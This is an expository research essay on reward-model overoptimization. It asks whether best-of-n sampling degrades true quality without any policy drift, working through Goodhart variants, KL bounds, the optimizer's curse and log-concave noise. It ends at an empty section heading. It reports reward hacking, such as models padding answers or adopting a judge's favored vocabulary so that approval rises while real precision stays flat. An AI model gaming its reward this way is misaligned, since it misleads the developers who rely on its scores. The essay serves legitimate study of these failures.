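# Whether Reward Overoptimization Occurs Without Any Policy Distribution Shift

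## The question, and three meanings of distribution shift

Research on reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Each answer a user reads is sampled from that distribution. To improve the answers, developers need a measure of quality to optimize, but for most requests nobody can write one down. They usually substitute a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairwise comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

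Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this recipe at OpenAI to summaries of Reddit posts and released about 65,000 human comparisons. Their reward model gives each summary a score r and is trained so that the difference between two scores predicts the human choice. The predicted probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Only differences enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. The data are noisy, since on a subset of the comparisons the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

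A score learned in this way is a proxy reward. The gold reward is the quality it stands in for, which nobody observes directly in ordinary use. To study the difference between the two, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model. Its scores count as gold and decide every comparison, and a smaller model trained on those comparisons supplies the proxy. This makes gold reward easy to measure, but they acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really intend. Several later experiments use the same design.

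Developers optimize against the proxy in two main ways. Reinforcement learning updates the policy's weights so that responses with high proxy reward become more likely. This produces a new policy, and responses that were once extremely rare can become its ordinary output. Best-of-n sampling does not change the weights. It draws n responses from the reference policy (the policy before any optimization), scores them all, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

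Gao and colleagues illustrate the second procedure with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The same unchanged model wrote both answers. With n = 30,000, the selected answer was about potholes, and its gold reward rose to 0.55. A single prompt therefore proves little, because the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

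### A widening gap and a fall

As either procedure optimizes harder, the average proxy reward of the returned responses can increasingly exceed their average gold reward, which widens the proxy–gold gap, or the gold reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. The literature often conflates these two outcomes. Only the second counts as overoptimization here. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) similarly defines it as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Usage elsewhere is looser. Gao and colleagues introduce overoptimization as optimization that ends up harming the true objective, but they measure its amount partly by the gap when they compare policies of different sizes.

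If the gold reward falls while the proxy reward rises, the gap between them widens, but the gap can also widen without a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs, all with a gold reward of zero, where the proxy wrongly gives the middle one a score of 1. Any method that shifts probability toward the middle output raises the proxy reward and widens the gap, while the gold reward stays the same. The paper also reports a case from a production system, where a revised prompt led the system to write its rationales in vocabulary that an automated judge favored. The judge's approval rate for the rationales rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the system's precision at finding defects neither rose nor fell.

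An imperfect proxy also doesn't guarantee that gold reward will fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, under certain regularity conditions, average gold reward changes direction at most once. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak in the rise-then-fall case the hacking threshold. Explaining the gap between proxy and gold reward therefore does not by itself explain a fall in gold reward, and several arguments about best-of-n explain the gap much better than the fall.

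Measuring the gap also requires putting the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale. A proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant ranks every pair of responses correctly, so selecting responses with it does no harm, but subtracting the gold reward from it still leaves a gap. Gao and colleagues therefore shift each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average score is zero, scale the gold scores to unit variance, and recalibrate the proxies.

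### Goodhart's law, and two of its variants

The general idea goes back at least to 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

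Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms, two of which matter for best-of-n. Regressional Goodhart arises because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets players who are better than average but not as good as their height suggests. Extremal Goodhart arises because cases where the measure is extreme may differ in kind from the ordinary cases in which people observed its relation to the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an approximation that omits terms too small to matter in the observed range and fails where those terms grow large. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

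Manheim and Garrabrant say explicitly that regressional and extremal Goodhart both need only selection pressure, with no intervention in the system that generates the cases. The definitions therefore don't support pairing the regressional variant with best-of-n and the extremal one with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n can lead to extremal Goodhart with the policy unchanged if the top-scoring response out of 10,000 is a strange one.

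### The two explanations

One explanation of overoptimization relies on selection alone. A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, even among new responses from the distribution that supplied its training data. Picking the highest-scoring of n responses therefore favors overrated ones, and this bias grows with n. Khalaf and colleagues compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. On this view, the errors were present from the start, and optimization only concentrates probability on them. Wahi similarly argues that a proxy can already have a large error near the reference policy, so distance from that policy is only one source of growing error.

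This account of the gap is hard to dispute, but to explain the fall it needs a further premise about the size of the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. They find only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancies are normally distributed. When the discrepancies follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so selecting harder on the measure lowers the goal.

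The rival explanation is drift. A reward model's accuracy is always relative to some distribution of responses, and an optimized policy produces a different one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states formally that good predictions on the training distribution do not guarantee good behavior on the distribution the optimized policy induces, which may put weight on outputs that were rare or absent in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch in preference-prediction quality between those two distributions, and describes reward hacking as a kind of distribution shift. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues were already subtracting a penalty from the reward for moving the policy away from its starting point, in part to stop it from producing summaries too unlike those in the reward model's training data.

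For example, suppose that longer answers are always better in the training data, and that the reward model learns to reward length itself. Beyond some length, longer answers stop being better, but the training data contain no answers long enough to correct the reward model. A policy that learns to write ever longer answers then raises its proxy reward while the quality of its answers falls. Gao and colleagues give this example, and report that overlong answers were a real problem in their other experiments.

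They also give the main argument that selection doesn't fully explain overoptimization. If gold reward and error are independent and both normally distributed, expected gold reward always rises with proxy reward, though more slowly. But their measured gold reward rose and then fell. They infer that either the errors violate those assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved. They say they expect the main cause to be extremal Goodhart, in which samples leave the reward model's training distribution. But a defender of the selection explanation would propose the alternative they mention, that the errors have a different distribution.

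They apply their reading to both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The word "shift" makes this look odd at first, because the policy doesn't change under best-of-n.

### What it is that shifts

Distribution shift can mean at least three things when someone optimizes against a proxy. The policy that writes the candidate responses may change (drift in the strict sense). The distribution of the responses that the procedure finally returns may change (output shift). The responses that the reward model scores may come from a different distribution than the responses in its training data (training mismatch).

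| | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: does the policy that writes the candidates change? | Yes | No |
| Output shift: does the distribution of returned responses change? | Yes | Yes |
| Training mismatch: do the scored responses come from outside the reward model's training distribution? | Usually, and more so as training goes on | It depends on whose responses trained the reward model |

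Best-of-n involves no drift by definition, because the reference policy wrote every response that the procedure returns. Output shift is just as certain, and it can be large. If the policy writes a particular response once in 100 tries and the proxy ranks it above everything else, then with n = 100 the procedure returns it with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent of the time. The overall shift, measured by KL divergence (the average logarithm of how many times likelier a returned response has become), grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

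Training mismatch varies across experiments. Aouad and colleagues trained their proxies on comparisons between responses from one fixed policy, then ran best-of-n on new responses from the same policy, so only the prompts changed. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied an existing reward model to answers to grade-school math problems from a different developer's language model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and had dropped to 71.5 percent at n = 512. They attribute the drop to atypical responses outside the reward model's training distribution, which are more likely to be selected as n grows. They may be right, but the candidates came from a different distribution even at n = 1, so the result doesn't show whether the drop was due to the mismatch or just to selecting for the reward model's errors.

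Even when the distributions match perfectly, a reward model learns from a finite sample and may never see rare kinds of response. Aouad and colleagues used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with two responses in each, and selected from as many as 8,192 candidates per prompt. A kind of response that turns up once in 8,192 draws would occur about 73 times in the largest training set and most likely never in the smallest. If it is absent, it is still in-distribution by definition, but the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. The claims that best-of-n selects in-distribution errors and that it finds responses unlike anything in the training data can therefore both describe the same event.

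The answer to the title question therefore depends on which shift it refers to. If it refers to drift, the answer is yes, because best-of-n keeps the policy fixed and Gao and colleagues still saw gold reward fall. If it refers to output shift, the answer is no, because an unchanged distribution of returned responses has an unchanged average gold reward. Training mismatch is the case that needs evidence, since the question there is whether, and why, gold reward falls under best-of-n when the candidates come from the same distribution as the reward model's training data.

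## How far best-of-n moves the distribution of outputs

Best-of-n leaves the reference policy unchanged, but it changes how likely a user is to receive any given response. The size of the change depends almost entirely on n, which can be seen by ranking the policy's possible responses to a single prompt by proxy reward. A response's proxy quantile, u, is the share of the policy's output that scores no higher than that response, so a response at u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90 percent of what the policy writes. If scores are continuous, so that two draws never tie, the quantile of a new draw from the policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

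### The density ratio and its cap

Best-of-n returns a response at or below reward quantile u only when all n draws land at or below u. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the returned response, n·u^(n−1). A single draw has density 1 at every quantile, so n·u^(n−1) is also the density ratio, which is how many times likelier best-of-n is than a single draw to return a response at quantile u. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) starts from the same expression.

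Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 makes the highest-scoring response 1,000 times more likely and a response at the 99.9th percentile 368 times more likely. A response at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times less likely, because a thousand draws nearly always contain something that scores higher. Only the top 0.7 percent of responses become more likely.

Since u cannot exceed 1, the density ratio cannot exceed n. This limit holds even if scores aren't continuous, because best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in one draw. The same limit applies to any group of responses. If the policy writes gibberish once in a million tries on average, best-of-1,000 returns gibberish at most once in a thousand, however high its proxy score.

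Best-of-n also cannot expand the support, the set of outputs the reference policy could write. This is a weak guarantee for language models, which typically give nearly every string some tiny probability. The cap of n on the density ratio is more informative. Under that cap, even best-of-60,000 will not, in practice, return a string with probability 10^−20. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures how far a policy has strayed by the probability that its response has a density ratio of at least c. For best-of-n, that probability is zero once c exceeds n.

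### KL divergence and the second moment

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the returned responses. The logarithm of n·u^(n−1) is log n + (n−1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n under best-of-n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is lower than log n, the logarithm of the cap, because most returned responses have density ratios somewhat below the cap. The difference, (n−1)/n, is a little under one nat for large n. A rule that sampled evenly from the top 1/n of the distribution would have a KL divergence of log n.

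The second moment of the density ratio, the average of its square over responses from the reference policy, also summarizes the shift. Integrating n²·u^(2n−2) from 0 to 1 gives n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. This is also the average density ratio of the responses that best-of-n returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists the chi-squared divergence, (n−1)²/(2n−1), which is the second moment minus one.

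| n (the cap on the density ratio) | KL divergence (nats) | Second moment | Share of reference responses that become likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 0.7% |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 4,096 | 0.11% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 0.018% |

Gao and colleagues chose their formula for gold reward under best-of-n from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Aouad and colleagues went up to 8,192. These settings are close together on the KL scale, because each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* concludes from this logarithmic growth that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization. The second moment, however, grows in proportion to n. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 adds only four nats, but it concentrates the output on a slice of the distribution about 40 times thinner.

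### Why the formula is only an upper bound

A language model's responses are discrete, so the same answer can come up twice among the n draws, and the two copies tie. OpenAI therefore states the KL formula only for distributions with no point masses, meaning no single response has positive probability. Several later papers used the formula as if it were exact.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that log n − (n − 1)/n is never smaller than the true KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy, so the formula gives an upper bound. The exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular response is F^n − G^n, where F is the share of the original policy's output that scores at or below the response and G is the share that scores strictly below it. In the paper's simplest example, a model writes 0 or 1 with equal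 probability and the reward model prefers 1, so best-of-n returns 1 with probability 1 − 1/2^n. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the output can only move from a coin flip to a certainty. The upper bound is 1.4 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing with n.

The error depends on how likely individual responses are. If no response has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so at n = 1,000 a δ of one in ten million keeps the error below 0.2 nats. Long, open-ended answers usually meet this kind of condition, since a model rarely writes the same three paragraphs twice, but short factual answers don't. When Beirami and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 9B model the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Once n is large relative to 1/ε, where ε is the probability of the top-scoring response, the overshoot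 grows without limit, roughly as log(nε).

Mroueh derives the same bound by writing the proxy reward as a function of an exponentially distributed random variable, for which the KL formula is exact. When scores are discrete, the function maps many values of that variable to one score. Merging values this way cannot increase the KL divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound. Equality holds when scores are continuous and each response has its own score.

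Gao and colleagues computed all their best-of-n distances from the formula, so their distances of about 6 and 10 nats are upper bounds. If the true distances are smaller, gold reward peaked after less movement than the plots indicate. With ties, the cap of n still holds, and Mroueh shows that the chi-squared figure also becomes an upper bound.

### The ideal solution of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty seeks the policy that maximizes average proxy reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The exact solution, called exponential tilting, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(β × proxy reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger β means a weaker penalty and a stronger tilt. Like best-of-n, the tilt only reweights responses the reference policy can already produce.

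Under tilting, the density ratio depends on the score itself and has no fixed cap, whereas under best-of-n it depends on a response's rank, so it makes no difference whether the top response wins by a little or a lot. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, state that the tilted solution exists essentially when exp(β × proxy reward) has a finite average under the reference policy. Heavy-tailed scores violate this condition. A model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so the average is always finite in practice, but a handful of extreme scores can dominate it.

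If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, tilting has a KL divergence of β²/2, so matching the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000 takes a β of about 3.44. The average proxy reward then rises by 3.44 standard deviations under tilting and by 3.24 under best-of-1,000. But tilting makes a response five standard deviations above average about 79,000 times likelier, while best-of-1,000 makes it just under 1,000 times likelier. At three standard deviations above average, tilting makes a response 82 times likelier and best-of-1,000 makes it 259 times likelier. The second moment of this likelihood ratio is about 136,000 for tilting and 500 for best-of-1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the second moment, minus one, to measure how well the reference policy covers a tilted policy. Two procedures with the same KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in how much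 they rely on the rarest, highest-scoring responses.

Best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt, because its ratio n·u^(n−1) equals n·exp((n−1)·log u). The tilt has strength n−1 and applies to the logarithm of the quantile u instead of the score. That logarithm is never above zero, whereas a score may have no upper limit.

Sampling can also approximate the tilted distribution without training. The method in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n responses from the unchanged policy and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward). The KL divergence between its output and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With enough samples, a frozen policy can therefore produce nearly the same distribution of outputs as ideal reinforcement learning, without any drift. Actual training may not reach this ideal. Gao and colleagues set the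 KL penalty to zero in most of their runs, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n.

Aouad and colleagues simulated the tilt by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. This reweighting can make a response at most 8,192 times more likely, the same cap as best-of-8,192. The experiment fairly tests a different weighting rule, but it doesn't test the extreme ratios that an exact tilt can produce.

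### Best-of-n is nearly optimal, by the proxy's own ranking

Gui and colleagues asked which reweighting of the reference policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. The win rate is the probability that a response from the new policy outscores a fresh response from the reference policy. For best-of-n it is n/(n+1). Suppose we draw n + 1 responses from the reference policy, and best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of the first n. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score highest overall, so the last one beats the pick with probability 1/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues show that n/(n+1) is an upper bound when ties are possible.

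The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL is an exponential tilt of the quantile u. Gui and colleagues compared it with best-of-n at equal KL and found that their win rates differ by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7 percent of comparisons and the optimal policy about 67.6 percent, and it is smaller for larger n. They conclude that best-of-n is "essentially optimal".

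In the theorem, the score that selects an output also decides whether it wins. When that score is a proxy, the theorem means that best-of-n moves outputs up the proxy's ranking about as efficiently as any method could, and that ranking includes the proxy's mistakes. The theorem does not cover gold reward. Win rate also ignores margins, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward for a given KL is instead the tilt of the raw score, whose ratios are uncapped.

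### In the distribution, but hardly in the data

Even when the reference policy generated the reward model's training data, the data may contain few or no responses of a rare type. A set of M comparisons contains 2M responses, so a type that the policy generates with probability p should appear about 2Mp times.

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 comparisons of the policy's own responses (180,000 responses) and held out another 10,000 comparisons. The last two columns show the chance that a set of n candidates contains at least one response of the given type.

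| Probability of the type | Expected appearances in training | Chance among 1,000 candidates | Chance among 60,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 3 | 1.7% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.1% | 5.8% |

For a type of response that occurs once in 1,000 responses, the reward model has 180 examples to learn from, so a consistent mistake about it has a fair chance of being corrected. For a type that occurs once in 60,000, it has three examples. Each appears in a single comparison, which records which of two responses was better but not by how much. For a one-in-a-million type, there is about an 84 percent chance that the data contain no examples. Any particular type this rare is also unlikely to turn up among the candidates, but a language model can write many rare types, and overrating just one that does turn up can be enough to mislead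 the selection.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much training data covers the responses that best-of-n selects. Best-of-n returns responses mostly from around the top 1/n of the proxy's ranking, and a sample of 2M responses should contain about 2M/n from that range. With 180,000 training responses, this comes to 180 at n = 1,000 and 3 at n = 60,000. The true number may be lower because the proxy was trained on these responses, so a type of response it badly overrates is more likely to reach the top if the data contained no examples to bring its score down.

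These counts pool all prompts, but selection takes place within one prompt at a time, and the coverage of any single prompt is much thinner. Aouad and colleagues had an unusually dense dataset, with 300 comparisons for each training prompt, but that is only 600 responses per prompt. Their evaluation prompts were all new and had no comparisons, so the reward model had to generalize to them from other prompts. This works for features that recur across prompts, such as padding or a confident tone, but much less well for an error peculiar to one question, such as a wrong but plausible solution to a riddle.

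Missing data do not always lead to error, because a neural network can often judge a response it has never seen by its resemblance to ones it has. To derive theoretical limits, Aouad and colleagues assume instead that the gold reward of one response reveals nothing about another's. The data contain at most 2M responses, and any other response has an expected gold reward equal to the average, whatever its proxy score. Under that assumption, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or roughly the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller. Once the KL budget is the larger of the two, further optimization helps only if the reward model generalizes. Real reward models generalize partially, and they have to generalize most at large n, when best-of-n returns responses that are fully in-distribution yet almost absent from training.

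## How selecting the top score widens the gap between proxy and gold reward

In the simplest version of the selection explanation, a response's proxy reward equals its gold reward plus an error independent of the gold reward. The error has the same distribution in the training data and in new responses, so this version includes neither drift nor training mismatch.

Statisticians call such an error noise, but it is random only because the policy's responses are random. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores would not reduce the error as it would for a noisy measurement.

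### Normal noise

Suppose that gold reward and error both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues prove that a response with proxy reward p then has an expected gold reward of

average gold + (p − average proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)),

where Var stands for variance. With two normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line, and its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Because the error is independent of gold reward, the covariance of proxy and gold is just Var(gold), and the variance of the proxy is the sum of the two variances. Gao and colleagues interpret the fraction as a division of effort: optimization is split between improving gold reward and selecting for error, in proportion to their variances. They also show that the formula holds approximately for errors that are not normal, as long as gold reward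 is normal and the errors stay within a narrow range.

The formula applies to the winner of best-of-n because the selection depends only on proxy rewards. Once we know the winner's proxy reward, knowing that it beat n − 1 others gives us no more information about its gold reward.

If both variances are 1 and both averages are 0, the proxy has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77 for n = 16, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the top-scoring sample's average proxy reward, and half of that is its average gold reward.

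| n | Proxy reward of the winner | Gold reward of the winner | Gold reward if gold itself picked the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 6.04 | 3.02 | 4.27 |

The gap here equals the gold reward, since each is half of the proxy reward. Both grow slowly but without limit, roughly with the square root of log n, and gold reward never falls.

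This proxy misranks a quarter of all response pairs, yet best-of-n with it still achieves 71 percent of the improvement that selecting by gold reward would achieve. With an error variance of 9, the proxy misranks about 40 percent of pairs. At n = 1,000, the selected response then has a proxy reward of about 10.2 and a gold reward of about 1.0. Selecting with such a poor proxy greatly overstates the reward and loses most of the possible improvement, but drawing more candidates still raises gold reward a little.

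### Log-concave noise

The guarantee against a fall holds for any distribution of gold reward with a finite average, provided that the error is independent of gold reward and has a log-concave density. A density is log-concave if the slope of its logarithm never increases from left to right. The normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a parabola that opens downward. *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) also lists the logistic and Laplace distributions. Log-concave densities have tails that shrink at least exponentially fast, which excludes heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto and the Cauchy.

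The proof compares two possible gold rewards, say 1 and 3, for a response with proxy reward p. The error is p − 3 if the gold reward is 3 and p − 1 if it is 1. The evidence for 3 over 1 is the likelihood ratio f(p − 3) / f(p − 1), where f is the density of the error. For standard normal errors this ratio equals e^(2p − 4), so each extra point of proxy reward multiplies it by about 7.4.

For any other log-concave error, the ratio also never falls as p rises. Its logarithm changes at a rate equal to the slope of log f at p − 3 minus the slope at p − 1. This rate is never negative, because the slope of a concave function never increases from left to right and p − 3 is to the left of p − 1. The same holds for any two gold rewards.

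By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response has the higher of two gold rewards equal the odds before scoring times this ratio. A higher proxy reward therefore shifts the odds toward the higher gold reward in any pair, which moves the whole distribution of gold reward upward. Paul Milgrom established this result in 1981, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves that no quantile of the hidden quantity, here the gold reward, falls as the observed score rises.

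Adding a candidate either raises the highest proxy reward or leaves it unchanged. Expected gold reward never falls as the winning proxy reward rises, so it never falls as the number of candidates n rises. If the conditions hold for every prompt, the result also holds for the average over prompts.

The statistician Bradley Efron proved a related theorem in 1965. As *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on R^2* (2017) restates it, when two independent quantities both have log-concave densities, each tends to be larger when their sum is larger. Here the two quantities are gold reward and error, and their sum is the proxy reward. If both have log-concave densities, the winner's average error, which is the average gap between its proxy and gold reward, grows with n or stays level, and so does its average gold reward. The gap can behave differently if gold reward doesn't meet this condition.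 If gold reward had a heavy tail and the error were normal, the very highest proxy rewards would mostly belong to excellent responses, and the gap would eventually shrink.

Light-tailed error also doesn't guarantee that expected gold reward rises with proxy reward. Suppose that gold reward is standard normal, and that the error is almost always close to zero but adds 10 points to one response in a hundred, regardless of quality. A response with a proxy reward of 4 almost certainly has a gold reward of about 4. A response with a proxy reward of 7 almost certainly has a gold reward of about −3, because a gold reward of 7 is far rarer than a gold reward of −3 combined with the 10-point error. The error is light-tailed and independent of quality, yet the response with the higher proxy reward has the lower expected gold reward. More generally, for any error density that is not log-concave, there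 is some distribution of gold reward for which expected gold reward falls somewhere as proxy reward rises.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

"Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations" (Capen, Clapp and Campbell, 1971) described the winner's curse of auctions in a petroleum engineering journal, long before reward models existed. Bidders suffer the curse even if each one's estimate is right on average.

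*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the effect occurs even without rival bidders. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's first example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the average disappointment. With ten options, it is 1.54. The options and the estimation method stay the same, so no distribution shifts, and the disappointment comes entirely from picking the highest estimate.

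Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that applies well beyond the normal distribution. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates. The average overestimate of the chosen option therefore cannot be negative.

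This proof does not require the errors to be independent or their distribution to have a particular shape. It also applies to best-of-n whenever the reward model's errors average zero among responses of equal gold reward. Showing that a gap exists therefore requires much weaker assumptions than showing that gold reward does not fall.

Smith and Winkler found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, because a clearly better option wins more often on merit. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their simulation. Positively correlated errors also reduce it. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, that error cannot affect which response scores highest.

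Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. In the example with two variances of 1, this means halving every proxy reward, which closes the gap. The ranking doesn't change, so best-of-n returns the same responses. A gap that comes only from independent normal noise therefore misleads a developer who takes the proxy reward at face value, but it doesn't make the responses any worse.

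*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, similarly distinguishes how far the estimate for the chosen treatment exceeds its true value from regret, the loss from not having chosen the best treatment. Regret depends only on the choice, not on the estimates. In the table above, the proxy overstates the gold reward of the best-of-1,000 winner by 2.29. The regret is about 0.95, since selecting by gold reward would have reached 3.24, but the winner's gold reward is still 2.29 higher than that of an ordinary response.

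### How well the arithmetic holds in practice

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested the same arithmetic on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposes four rewrites. The loop scores them on a small set of test questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the rewrites on 600 held-out questions, which gave a good estimate of their true quality.

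Their formula for the winner's overstatement multiplies the noise share of the variance, the standard deviation of the measured scores, and the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are scores. Across nine settings, they compared the share of the winner's measured advantage that survived on separate questions with the share the normal model predicted. The prediction was off by 0.064 on average, on a scale where 1 means the whole advantage survived. Using the actual distribution of quality cut this error to 0.034, because the normal model was too optimistic when quality had heavy tails. With 16 test questions, 1 to 51 percent of the measured advantage was real.

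Hu and Tang's results are good evidence that selecting on noisy scores inflates them, but only indirect evidence about reward models. Their noise came from short tests, and longer tests reduced it. In their preregistered runs, loops that kept every apparent improvement ended with scores 13 to 20 percentage points above held-out accuracy when tests had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it when tests had 256. A reward model's errors are fixed and need not resemble sampling noise.

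They also describe how ordinary noise can cause a decline. If the average rewrite is worse than the current instruction, and the rewrites barely differ, the loop sometimes accepts a harmful rewrite that got a lucky score. True performance then drifts down although every accepted rewrite appears to be a gain. This doesn't happen in best-of-n, because it doesn't compare its candidates with a better response it already holds. If all its candidates were equally good, noisy selection would leave gold reward flat.

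### The linear coefficient in the fitted curve

Gao and colleagues used the normal-noise model to interpret their measurements. For best-of-n, they fitted average gold reward with d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial slope of gold reward, and β bends the curve downward. Proxy reward rose roughly linearly with d, so they interpreted the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

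The normal-noise model supports the first half of this reading. In the example where both variances are 1, the winner's gold reward divided by d is 0.92 at n = 16 and about 0.95 at n = 60,000. The proxy reward is always twice the gold reward. Independent normal noise therefore predicts that both rewards rise almost linearly with d, at different slopes, and that β is about zero.

However, the difference in slopes is only a rough measure of noise. Gao and colleagues report that a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy rewards poorly, because the proxy curve is slightly concave. They also rescaled each proxy to predict the gold model's preferences as well as possible. If gold reward and error were independent and normal, this rescaling would do roughly what Smith and Winkler's adjustment does, and would remove most of the gap in advance. Any remaining difference in slope must then come partly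 from something else, possibly the separate rescaling of the gold scores. The normal-noise model also doesn't easily explain the reinforcement learning results. A larger reward model should make smaller errors, which in that model means a larger α. But Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all reward model sizes under reinforcement learning, whereas under best-of-n it changed smoothly with size.

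These doubts concern how much of the gap is regressional. In-distribution error is still enough to produce a gap, without drift or unfamiliar responses. A fall in gold reward needs something more, because an independent error with a log-concave density cannot cause one at any n. The error might have heavy tails, or its size might depend on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models the second case, in which accuracy eventually collapses if the scores of incorrect answers vary more than those of correct ones.

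## When gold reward falls although the candidates stay the same

Independent error with a log-concave density slows the rise of gold reward under best-of-n but never reverses it. Some other kinds of error can make gold reward fall even when they are extremely rare, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

### One trap in a thousand

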